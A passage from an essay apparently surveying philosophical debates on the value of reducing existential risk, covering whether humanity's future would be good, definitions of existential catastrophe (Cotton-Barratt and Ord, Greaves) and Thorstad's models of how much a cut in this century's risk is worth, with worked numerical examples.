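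One commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* guessed that such correlations matter little, because broad strategic facts mostly determine how good the long-run future will be. People seek what makes them happy more often than what makes them unhappy, pain is probably no easier to create than pleasure, and the amount of satisfaction physically possible may be very large. All of this would hold just as well in a world that had narrowly escaped a war. The commenter therefore expects F to vary little between worlds. If it were 27% in the careful world and 25% in the careless one, the shortcut would overstate the gain by only 4%. The reply was that a full analysis might well support this, but until someone has done one, analysing the question is a better rule than minimising existential risk.

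The commenter's facts seem more relevant to whether F is positive than to how large it is. If people pursue their own happiness, the future might have positive value in every world, but F could still be 1% in one world and 50% in another, depending on the share that reasonable actors hold. That difference is enough to make the correlation important.

Other commenters questioned whether a narrow escape reveals much about the people who escaped. Many nuclear risks come from accidents, which aren't evidence of a violent psychology. If most of the risk is accidental, preventing nuclear war may be much like deflecting asteroids, though a civilisation that is careless with its weapons may be careless with other things. Behaviour also depends on circumstances and differs between people, so one leader's decision to launch a war would be weak evidence of how people will behave in a million years.

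Lukas Gloor, commenting in 2022, often used Trammell's reasoning but wasn't sure he had ever reached a useful conclusion with it. He suspected that it matters most where people start out very uncertain, and such people rarely have much impact. The reasoning does help identify some projects whose success is good news in itself. Trammell's example is encouraging people to care about a wider range of beings. This lowers the risk of war only if it makes people more considerate, so the worlds it saves tend to be good.

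### Would a surviving civilisation do more good than harm?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend something like Bostrom's assumption that future lives would be worth living. They add up welfare across all sentient beings, counting new happy lives as good and new miserable lives as bad. They also assume that nearly all of the future's value or disvalue lies in space, where most future beings would live.

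Brauner and Grosse-Holz start by imagining that today's world spreads to other planets. Most people seem content with their lives, but farmed land animals outnumber humans three or four to one, and most of them probably have lives not worth living. Wild vertebrates outnumber humans about ten thousand to one, and there are at least a hundred million insects and spiders for every person. Most small animals die soon after birth, often painfully. In their model, the future has positive value if each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human gets a millionth of the weight on the first method but a thousandth on the second. They conclude that extrapolating from today's world doesn't settle whether the future would be good or bad overall.

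They put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. The preferences of whoever controls the future could relate to ours, or to the ones we would have after careful reflection, in three ways:

- *Parallel* preferences are for the same things that we value.
- *Orthogonal* preferences are for things that we think neither good nor bad. A machine that wants only paperclips has no objection to happy people, just as people have no objection to paperclips.
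- *Anti-parallel* preferences are for exactly the things that we think bad, such as suffering for its own sake.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think anti-parallel preferences, the opposite of ours, are unlikely because there are vastly more ways for preferences to differ from ours than to oppose them. Parallel preferences are much more likely, because future people may reflect on the same moral questions with more time, knowledge and intelligence. If the people in control share our values, they will use many resources to create what we think valuable. If their preferences are orthogonal to ours, neither shared nor opposed, hardly anyone will try to create what we think bad. So the good futures would contain more net value than the bad futures contain disvalue, even if most futures were not good.

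The argument can be restated with the formula for F. If reasonable actors hold a share *a* of resources and get full value from them, F is positive as long as

b > −a ÷ (1 − a)

where *b* is the value that everyone else gets from each unit of resources. With a share of 10%, the others would have to do at least a ninth as much harm per unit as reasonable actors do good. With a share of 1%, a little over a hundredth would be enough to cancel everything that the reasonable actors achieved. Indifference to suffering might do that much harm without any malice.

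Factory farming is the obvious precedent, since chickens suffer as a side effect of producing cheap meat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the harm to the animals outweighs the benefit to people, and that future civilisations may use sentient beings as tools in the same way. These could be animals, or digital minds that perform tasks or take part in simulations, and they may greatly outnumber the people in charge. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that even a little concern for such beings would make a large difference. People could probably avoid most of the suffering with little loss of productivity, and anyone who deliberately created minds for their happiness would produce far more welfare per unit of resources than using sentient tools would produce suffering.

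It is hard to be confident of this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves report that most people around the world express concern for farm animals, yet 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. So far, people's mild preference for cheap food has outweighed their mild aversion to cruelty.

The argument also assumes that it is about as easy to create good things as bad ones. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Anthis (2022) lists a reason to doubt this, which he calls the complexity asymmetry. A good life may require many things at once, such as pleasure, freedom, friendship and knowledge, while intense pain is enough to make a life terrible. If he is right, people with approximately the right values would probably miss most of what is good, and careless people would easily cause suffering. The future could still be good on average, but only if the rare futures in which people get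 everything right are good enough to make up for the rest.

### Views that give suffering extra weight

The answer also depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness and 5 units of suffering. If the two count equally, the future is worth 95. If suffering counts twenty times as much, it is worth zero, the same as extinction, and if suffering counts even more, it is worse than extinction. Two people who agree about what will happen can therefore disagree about whether it would be better for humanity to survive.

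On a stricter view, no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Almost any large future would then be worse than an empty universe, since it would probably contain some extreme suffering. Many people find this view absurd because it implies that a world with nobody in it is better than one where countless billions have wonderful lives and one person is tortured.

The view that happiness and suffering cancel out also has a disturbing implication, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For any world full of happy people, there is a better world in which a much larger population lives in agony, provided that enough other people have lives barely worth living. This is because enough small amounts of happiness can outweigh any amount of agony. Since each view has consequences that most people would reject, it is reasonable to be uncertain which is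 right. People who are uncertain should be less confident that survival would be good than if they simply added up happiness and suffering.

Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* accepts longtermists' view of what is valuable but argues that people may give extra weight to a choice's worst possible outcomes. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and the future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. The future's expected value is 20, but a cautious person who treats the bad outcome as though its probability were 60% would value it at −20, which is worse than extinction. The paper concludes that decision theories of this kind sometimes recommend hastening human extinction.

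Even someone who held one of these views would have strong reasons not to try to cause a disaster. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might build a crueller civilisation. Anyone who thinks they might be wrong about how much weight to give suffering should also hesitate to do something irreversible that nearly everyone else would regard as monstrous.

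### How sure can anyone be of the sign?

Anthis collected arguments on both sides because he thought earlier writers, including Brauner and Grosse-Holz, had considered only a few of them. Many of his arguments come in pairs, in which similar facts support opposite predictions.

| Subject | Reason to expect a good future | Reason to expect a bad future |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a long record of harming each other and animals |
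| Intentions | People usually want good things, and technology helps them get what they want | People also want power, status and novelty, often at others' expense |
| Evolution | Selection can favour altruism, especially towards later generations | Selection spreads genes, whether or not their carriers are happy |
| Power | Beings that can suffer may usually be able to protect themselves | The most numerous minds may be small, strange and powerless |
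| Relations between groups | Cooperation benefits everyone who takes part | Groups may threaten to create suffering, and sometimes do it |

Anthis scored each argument by how strong he thought it was and combined the scores in various ways. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative, 30% weakly positive and almost none highly positive. These percentages show only how his answer varies with the method of combining scores, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. Another person's scores could produce completely different percentages. Anthis warns readers to be very skeptical of all such estimates.

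Another problem is that the arguments overlap. Factory farming appears as evidence that humans do harm, that they intend harm (since they could stop and choose not to), and that most harm is unintended. Anthis tries to divide each fact among the arguments it supports, but there is no obvious way to do this. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* concludes that thinking properly about bad futures makes extinction look more like the lesser evil. Its writers had agreed to argue against reducing extinction risk before they began, so their conclusion is weak evidence that the arguments on that side are stronger overall.

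*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, asks what follows if nobody can tell whether the long-term future will be good or bad. Its case for ignorance rests mainly on the record of forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of expert political and economic predictions fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. Some demographers think nobody should forecast population more than about 30 years ahead. By contrast, estimates of the future's value assume that people will have good lives for between a hundred million and ten billion years.

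According to the preprint, if people are completely ignorant about the long-term future, they should regard every possible utopia as exactly as likely as a matching dystopia. The good and bad futures then cancel, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction is still worthwhile, but only because it saves the lives of people alive today.

The preprint applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. The original estimate assumed that extinction would destroy 10¹⁶ years of life. Counting only 50 years for each of the eight billion people alive today reduces that to 4 × 10¹¹ years, so each year of life saved costs 25,000 times as much. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top health charities save a year of life for about $100. The proposal saves a year of life for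 less than that on five of six estimates if all future life counts as good, but on only one if the long-term future is given no value.

Complete ignorance is an extreme assumption, and a very small departure from it changes the result. According to the preprint, a 50.1% probability that the future would be good on balance is enough for the proposal to beat the health charities on four of the six estimates. The arithmetic is simple. On the preprint's assumptions, a good future has on average half as much net value as the best one, and a bad future is equally far below zero. The expected number of good years of life is then

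(0.501 − 0.499) × ½ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹³

which is only a thousandth of the original figure but still 25 times the years that living people stand to lose.

The preprint concludes from this that the case for preventing extinction is fairly robust. But by the same arithmetic, if the probability of a good future were 49.9%, saving humanity would lead to an expected 10¹³ years of net misery, which would outweigh the benefit to people alive today many times over. Nobody can estimate this probability to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the calculation reassures only someone who already has a reason to lean towards optimism.

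Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about preferences may provide such a reason. A poor forecasting record shows that people can't predict events in the distant future, not that utopia and dystopia are equally likely. Nobody can predict what a stranger will do in ten years, but she will probably be trying to make her own life better rather than worse. It is much less certain that she will be trying to do the same for the beings in her power.

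### What survival makes possible, and what extinction would leave behind

People who are unsure whether the future will be good sometimes argue that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide. Those descendants could stay at home if they found that settling space would do more harm than good, whereas extinction can't be undone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this *option value* is real but small. Their example, which uses invented numbers, assumes that good and indifferent people are equally likely to control the future, and that we are equally likely to discover, after reflection, that preventing suffering matters most or that happiness matters as well.

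| What matters, on reflection | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly preventing suffering | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness as well as suffering | −5 | 100 |

The average of the four outcomes is −3.75. If good people can decide not to settle space when they see that it would be bad, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. The −100 doesn't change, because indifferent people wouldn't use the option. The people most likely to hold back for moral reasons would also have done the least harm by going ahead. Anthis similarly objects that it is circular to reassure pessimists by saying that humanity will use its options well, since this is what they doubt. He adds that a civilisation spreading through space in self-copying probes may have no way to stop.

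Extinction might not leave the universe empty. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, aliens could settle the same region of space, or the AI system that killed humanity could settle it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that such successors would probably have values further from ours than our own descendants would. People who are pessimistic about humanity's future should therefore be less inclined to see extinction as an improvement. But they should prefer survival only if the successors would be bad enough to outweigh the chance that they never appear. If that chance is three in four, the successors would have to do more than four times as much harm as humanity. Successors who arrived millions of years later would also reach less of space, and if their preferences were unrelated to ours, they might create little that we would consider good or bad. The argument is strongest for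 AI, since a system that destroyed humanity could begin to spread at once. Preventing an AI takeover could therefore appeal even to pessimists.

If humanity survives, it could also relieve suffering that already exists. The philosopher David Pearce points out that only humans or their successors could end the cruelties of nature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz extend this idea to the rest of the universe with an estimate based on what they describe as wild guesses. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would want to help, in which case altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad. They also assume that future people will put 40 times as many resources into helping as into deliberate harm. On these figures, humanity would remove about twice as much disvalue as it created.

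The result depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. At 21 to 1, humanity would create as much disvalue as it removed, and at 10 to 1 it would create more than twice as much. The estimate also leaves out harm done through indifference, which is probably the more serious danger.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's last argument depends least on what happens in space. Most things that could kill everyone are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and bring down societies, leaving survivors who would eventually rebuild. Efforts to prevent extinction by pandemic or nuclear war usually also reduce the risk of these smaller catastrophes. A collapse could lead to harsher values, or to a race for dangerous technologies among people short of resources, and both would be bad on almost any moral view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate very roughly that preventing such catastrophes adds half as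 much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. Much of this work also requires countries to cooperate, which might make the future better whether or not it prevents extinction.

Others doubt that a collapse would do so much lasting damage. Christiano thinks a rebuilt civilisation would recover most of its altruistic potential, because its people would keep reflecting and probably arrive at good values in the end. Brian Tomasik, a writer who prioritises reducing suffering, once thought preventing catastrophes might be good on his view but became less hopeful. He came to believe that some dangers, such as the malicious use of biotechnology, have a substantial chance of killing everyone compared with their chance of merely causing chaos. Preventing them would then mostly affect whether there is a future at all, which he doesn't regard as clearly good.

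Someone who is unsure about the value of survival therefore has reason to look closely at what each project does. Monitoring for new diseases can stop a pandemic while it is still small, which protects people now and prevents a collapse that might leave the world worse governed. A sealed refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through the worst possible pandemic would do neither. Nearly all of its long-term value would depend on the civilisation the survivors went on to build.

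## Is lost potential the right measure of a catastrophe?

A sealed refuge and a network that watches for new diseases both aim to prevent the loss of humanity's entire future, but they may do very different amounts of good. The good that a project does is the difference it makes to expected value:

Gain from an action = expected value with the action − expected value without it

Lost potential is the value of the best future we could feasibly reach minus the expected value of the future, and we may be unable to close most of that gap. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1,000 and the expected value is 80. One problem accounts for 900 of the missing 920, and another accounts for the remaining 20. A million dollars would solve a ten-thousandth of the large problem, for a gain of 0.09, or a tenth of the small one, for a gain of 2. Now suppose physicists discover that the best feasible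 future is worth 2,000, though the chance of reaching it is negligible. Lost potential more than doubles, but the two projects do as much good as before.

So the size of the lost potential doesn't measure how much good an action does. This matters for any argument that multiplies the value of an enormous future by a small reduction in risk. How far the objection goes depends on what people mean by an existential catastrophe and what happens after they avert one.

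### From extinction to expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) start with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. Under this definition the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though the regime's takeover had already done most of the damage.

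Bostrom's definition covers this case, since it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But the definition has a problem if there is a slight chance of escape. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out something that people have the same reasons to prevent. If it does count, and people later escape and recover, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential isn't something humanity either has or lacks, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

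Even on the improved definition, two existential catastrophes can differ enormously in how much they matter. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation before the takeover and nothing if the regime lasts, and the chance of escape is 1%. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later closes off the escape route, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe because it destroys most of the expected value that remained. But preventing the takeover would have been worth 99, while keeping the escape route open is worth only 1.

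Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the opposite kind of event, one that greatly increases expected value, an *existential eucatastrophe*, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". If people do escape, for example, expected value jumps from 1 to 100. The origin of life may also have been a eucatastrophe. Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so on his definition failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. A planet where life might have arisen but didn't would then be in a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

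### Greaves's four approaches

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares four ways to define the term, beginning with extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so she counts only premature extinction. It also shouldn't matter whether our descendants belong to our species or live on Earth. She arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This still leaves out other disasters that people worry about, such as a nuclear war that reduces the survivors to subsistence for good, or extreme climate change that permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support.

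Another approach is to count the value that an event actually destroys, but nobody can know this until the future is over. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The delay changes which people meet and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children becomes a permanent dictator. Most of the future's value is lost as a result, so on this definition your help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this might be acceptable, since refusing to help could just as easily have led to the same result. But the definition doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because nobody can recognise such a catastrophe in advance.

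Greaves prefers to define a catastrophe by lost expected value, which raises the question of what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss. In her example of a secret lock-in, a dictatorship has used advanced AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future is worth 0 if the dictatorship is permanent and 100 if it falls, and that everyone else thinks there is a 90% chance it will fall. They would put the future's expected value at 90. If someone then publishes proof that the dictatorship is permanent, that estimate falls to zero.

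The publication only revealed the damage, but it would be an existential catastrophe on a definition that counts any event that lowers people's estimate. Greaves therefore asks what the future would be like if the event happened, holding fixed everything that the event doesn't cause. Publishing proof doesn't make a dictatorship permanent, so on this test expected value stays at 90. This operation is called *counterfactual imaging*, and some decision theorists use it to separate actions that cause good results from actions that are only evidence of them.

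She also considers using objective chances instead of probabilities based on people's evidence. The chance that the dictatorship would last was close to 100% whether or not anyone knew it, so this approach gives the right answer about the secret lock-in. But it is hard to say which chances are relevant. A physicist who knew the position of every particle might give a very different chance of nuclear war than a political scientist would. Greaves therefore prefers evidence-based probabilities, though she thinks the choice is close.

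### Potential as a maximum and as an expectation

Most writers on existential risk use the remaining approach and define a catastrophe by lost potential. Greaves considers three things that "potential" could mean.

Potential could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But almost nothing is strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity, so extinction wouldn't reduce potential. Counting only realistic futures doesn't solve the problem, because a dictatorship with only a 1% chance of being overthrown would still leave the best realistic future about as good as it was.

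Forethought's definition of V* as the 99.99th centile of possible futures has a milder form of the same weakness. If 99% of the probability moves to worthless futures and the other 1% is spread as before, the new 99.99th centile is the old 99th centile. V* may therefore fall only slightly, even though almost all of the expected value is lost.

Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this definition because what makes many catastrophes catastrophic is that people won't follow that course. For example, the definition gives us no reason to worry about a permanent dictator, since it assumes that the dictator will behave as well as possible.

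The third possibility is that potential means expected value. Greaves concludes that this is the best way to understand the word, and that definitions based on potential are then equivalent to definitions based on expected value. She recommends talking about expected value directly because it is less confusing.

An invented example shows how badly the maximum can mislead. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20.

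| Event | Value of the best possible future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 60 |
| A dictatorship takes over, with a 1% chance of escape | 100 | 0.6 |
| A discovery creates a one-in-a-million chance of a future worth 1,000 | 1,000 | 60.001 |
| A constitution makes the future equally likely to be worth 80 or 60 | 80 | 70 |

Someone who cared only about the best possible future would be indifferent to the dictatorship, delighted by the discovery and opposed to the constitution.

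Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She requires the loss to be permanent to exclude cases like a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. That could be as bad as extinction, but it isn't the kind of disaster anyone expects. The restriction helps people focus on realistic dangers, but it gives no reason to care less about the sadist, because an action's effect on expected value includes short-lived harm as well as permanent harm.

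### What a long future adds

A project that makes a catastrophe less likely has a gain of

reduction in probability × (expected value without the catastrophe − expected value with it)

Even without the catastrophe, the expected value of the future is less than V*, because people who survive one danger still face all the later ones and may use the future badly.

A long future makes only some actions much more valuable. Ord's essay *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* defines an action's value as the area between two curves, which show humanity's value at each moment with and without the action. If an action makes humanity reach every later stage of progress a year sooner but doesn't change when humanity ends, humanity loses one year at today's level of value and gains one at its final level. The net gain is the difference in value between those two years, whether the future lasts for a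 million years or a billion. If faster progress also makes humanity end a year earlier, the only effect is the loss of a year like the present one.

By contrast, a fixed improvement that lasts for the whole future is worth a thousand times as much if the future is a thousand times as long. Ord argues that preventing an existential catastrophe can also have value proportional to the entire future, because the catastrophe would happen soon and rule out recovery. But this depends on how much of that future the survivors can expect to have.

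### The value of surviving one more century

The philosopher David Thorstad examines this using a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, the one behind Sittler's finding about halving this century's risk. In Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

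V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

There is a quick way to find the sum. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects as it does now. Therefore

V = (1 − r) × (v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The probability of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v + V, which equals v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

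f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk cancels out, which explains Sittler's result. Even eliminating this century's risk completely is worth only one century of human existence.

Lost potential does not affect this result. If the Earth remains habitable for another ten million centuries, the best possible future in this model is worth ten million times *v*. With a constant risk of 20%, humanity can expect only 4*v*, so nearly all of its potential is lost. If the Earth stayed habitable for twice as long, the lost potential would double, but halving this century's risk would still add only 0.5*v*. The extra time makes no practical difference because humanity has only about a one in five billion chance of surviving even a hundred centuries.

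Half a century of human existence is still enormously valuable. It includes billions of people's lives, and few other projects could do as much good. But the model removes the astronomical multiplier that makes even the tiniest reduction in risk look better than anything else. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of a century of human existence, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

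The same reasoning changes Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, because the estimate depends on how long humanity lasts. Thorstad (2023) notes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom must mean the total risk over a billion years, because each unit of risk removed saves the entire future only in that case. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. A project that cuts only this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves 50 lives in expectation if the risk is 20% in every century, and 10,000 if it is 0.1%.

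Bostrom's figure also assumes that the population stays at a billion. The Earth can support far more people than that, but the population may still fall below a billion if people choose to have fewer children. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Nobody can forecast birth rates that far ahead with much confidence, and a culture that prized large families might reverse the decline. Still, the projection illustrates the difference between how many people could live and how many we should expect.

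### Growth and lasting reductions in risk

The assumption that every century is equally valuable may seem too pessimistic, since future centuries could have more people with better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth f × v ÷ r. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth f × v × (2 − r) ÷ r². The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth.

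| Risk per century | Constant value | Value grows in a straight line | Value grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth in value matters most when risk is low, because humanity is then likely to survive into the more valuable centuries. This is awkward for people who argue for work on existential risk on the grounds that the risk is very high. According to Thorstad, a high risk either doesn't change the value of reducing it or lowers that value.

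Reducing risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If each century has the same value and a 20% risk, permanently cutting that risk by 10%, to 18%, adds the value of five-ninths of a century. Even a permanent 90% cut, to 2%, adds the value of only 45 centuries.

### If the danger passes

The model gives such modest results because, in it, anyone who survives this century faces the same danger in the next. The results change if the danger passes, as in Sittler's example of falling risk. Thorstad borrows a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan to name the *time of perils hypothesis*, the view that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

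Suppose each century we survive is worth v, and the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. If we survive this century, the later ones are worth 999v in expectation, so surviving is worth 1,000v in total. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, so it is worth 100v. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, halving this century's risk would be worth only 0.5v.

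The gain depends on how soon the danger passes and how safe humanity then becomes. The next table applies Thorstad's formula to a project that halves a 20% risk this century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 centuries | 8.1v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 centuries | 4.4v | 41v | 410v |
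| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, humanity almost certainly won't reach safety, and the later risk makes no difference.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more destructive still. For the risk to fall, people would have to become much better at controlling it. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they don't explain how this would reduce risk enough. For example, if countries united and acted for everyone's benefit, a country with 5% of the world's population would consider twenty times as many people as it does now. This might make it care twenty times as much about existential risk, but the hypothesis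 requires a far larger change.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that people should spend a growing part of their resources on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for the hypothesis. His main concerns are that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the risk, and that countries have little incentive to pay for safety that benefits everyone. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to deflect them towards it.

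Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the chance of a natural existential catastrophe in the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all causes. Thorstad doesn't address the possibility that an advanced AI system will end the danger, because he thinks the question is too complicated to settle in one paper.

These are good reasons not to take the hypothesis for granted, but the case for reducing risk doesn't require anyone to be confident of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Halving this century's risk is then worth

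0.1 × 100v + 0.9 × 0.5v = 10.45v

which is about twenty times as much as under constant risk. Even a 1% chance of safety would roughly triple the value of the project. To bring the value back to around half a century, a critic would have to show that lasting safety is extremely unlikely.

Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the commonly used figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to survive for about another 1,000 years. If it is 0.01%, humanity can expect about 10,000. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should expect about 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018% a year. This is much closer to 0.01% than to the average of the two risks, 0.055%.

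### How long an action's effects must last

The calculations so far mostly assume that a project reduces risk for exactly a century, but real projects may last for much less time. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model to years and defines an action's *persistence* as how long it reduces risk. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield in space against asteroids might last thousands of years.

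In one worked example, the risk of extinction is about 0.22% a year for the first century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Each year is worth as much as the present one, and the world ends after 10,000 years in any case. An action that halves the risk for just five years raises the expected value of the future from about 5,117 years to 5,145, a gain of 28.6 years.

An action that works for only five years can therefore have value far beyond those years. It raises the probability that civilisation survives by only about half a percentage point, but if civilisation survives because of it, its effect includes everything that happens afterwards. The law or institution that saved civilisation doesn't need to last, as long as civilisation does.

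Muñoz Morán also compares different levels of persistence for a much weaker action, one that cuts each year's risk by a ten-thousandth. The table gives the action's value in days of a world like ours, assuming the world's value stays constant over time.

| Persistence | Constant risk | High risk now, low risk later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 days | 0.6 days |
| 5 years | 0.2 days | 3.2 days |
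| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days |

When protection is short-lived, making it last ten times as long makes it about ten times as valuable. The returns diminish over longer periods because, if risk is constant, humanity will probably not be around to benefit from protection in the distant future, and if risk falls, there will be less danger to protect against. Extending protection from 50 years to 500 multiplies its value by about six if risk is constant and by less than two and a half if risk falls.

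Muñoz Morán guesses that few actions will reduce risk for more than 50 years, because political and technological changes erode their effects and someone else might have done the same thing a little later. If an action would protect people for ten years, but another group would have taken it five years later anyway, it adds only the first five years of protection. The guess is plausible for laws and institutions, though there is little evidence to test it.

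Assumptions about the future matter much more than persistence. If an action provides 50 years of protection, and risk and value are both constant, it is worth less than two days. If risk falls and value grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the same 50 years of protection are worth about 546,000 years, or about a hundred million times as much. A second dangerous period in the distant future reduces the action's value by only about a fifth on the report's default assumptions.

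Thorstad makes a related comparison for the $250 billion biosecurity project discussed in the previous section. The original calculation, which left out every other danger to humanity, put the cost of saving a year of life at between 12.5 cents and $5 on the highest of the three estimates of biological risk. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200 if the project reduces biological risk in every century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if it does so only in this one. If the total risk is 1% per century, saving a year of life costs no more than $50 even if the project reduces biological risk only in this century, which is below the $100 benchmark for the best health charities. So whether the project looks worthwhile depends more on the other dangers than on how long its protection lasts.

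### Where the saved probability goes

A more radical version of the objection is that preventing extinction might do almost nothing for the long-term future. According to *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on the EA Forum, making extinction less likely has to make other futures more likely, and most of these will be only slightly better. For example, if humanity doesn't die out in 2049, the last person might die in 2050.

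To show how small the effect could be, the post assumes that the added probability falls exponentially as the value of the future rises, which makes the gain practically zero for a future of 10⁵² lives. But this result depends on the choice of unit. The post counts value in single lives, so the added probability shrinks by almost two-thirds with each extra life. If it shrank by that proportion with every extra 10⁵² lives instead, the gain would be large. The argument gives no reason to prefer one rate over the other.

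The rate depends on what the danger is. If astronomers deflect an asteroid, people carry on with the same prospects as if it had never existed. But if humanity avoids a war because one officer refuses to launch a missile, the weapons and rivalries are still there, and a war may still follow. The post is right that supporters of reducing existential risk can't prove that an action has permanent effects by defining existential risk as a permanent loss. They have to explain why the people they save will stay safe.

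### What potential can still tell us

The size of the future matters because lost potential limits how much good anyone could do. No action can raise expected value above V*, so if the expected future were already worth 99% of V*, even a perfect project could add only the remaining 1%. But a large gap between the expected future and V* doesn't show that any available action would close much of it.

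To calculate how much good an action does from the size of the lost potential, we need to know how much the action changes the probability of survival, how likely humanity is to survive later dangers, and how well the survivors will use their resources. Suppose a project raises the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point, the chance of surviving all later dangers is 1%, and F is 10%. The project then adds a hundred-thousandth of potential value, which is a thousandth of the figure we would get by multiplying V* by one percentage point. If V* is large enough, the project may still do more good than any alternative.

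People who want to raise F also have to explain how their improvements will last. A campaign that makes people more considerate for fifty years might add very little to a billion-year future. It could add a great deal if people made irreversible decisions during those fifty years.

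## How much value is lost when those in control aim at something else?

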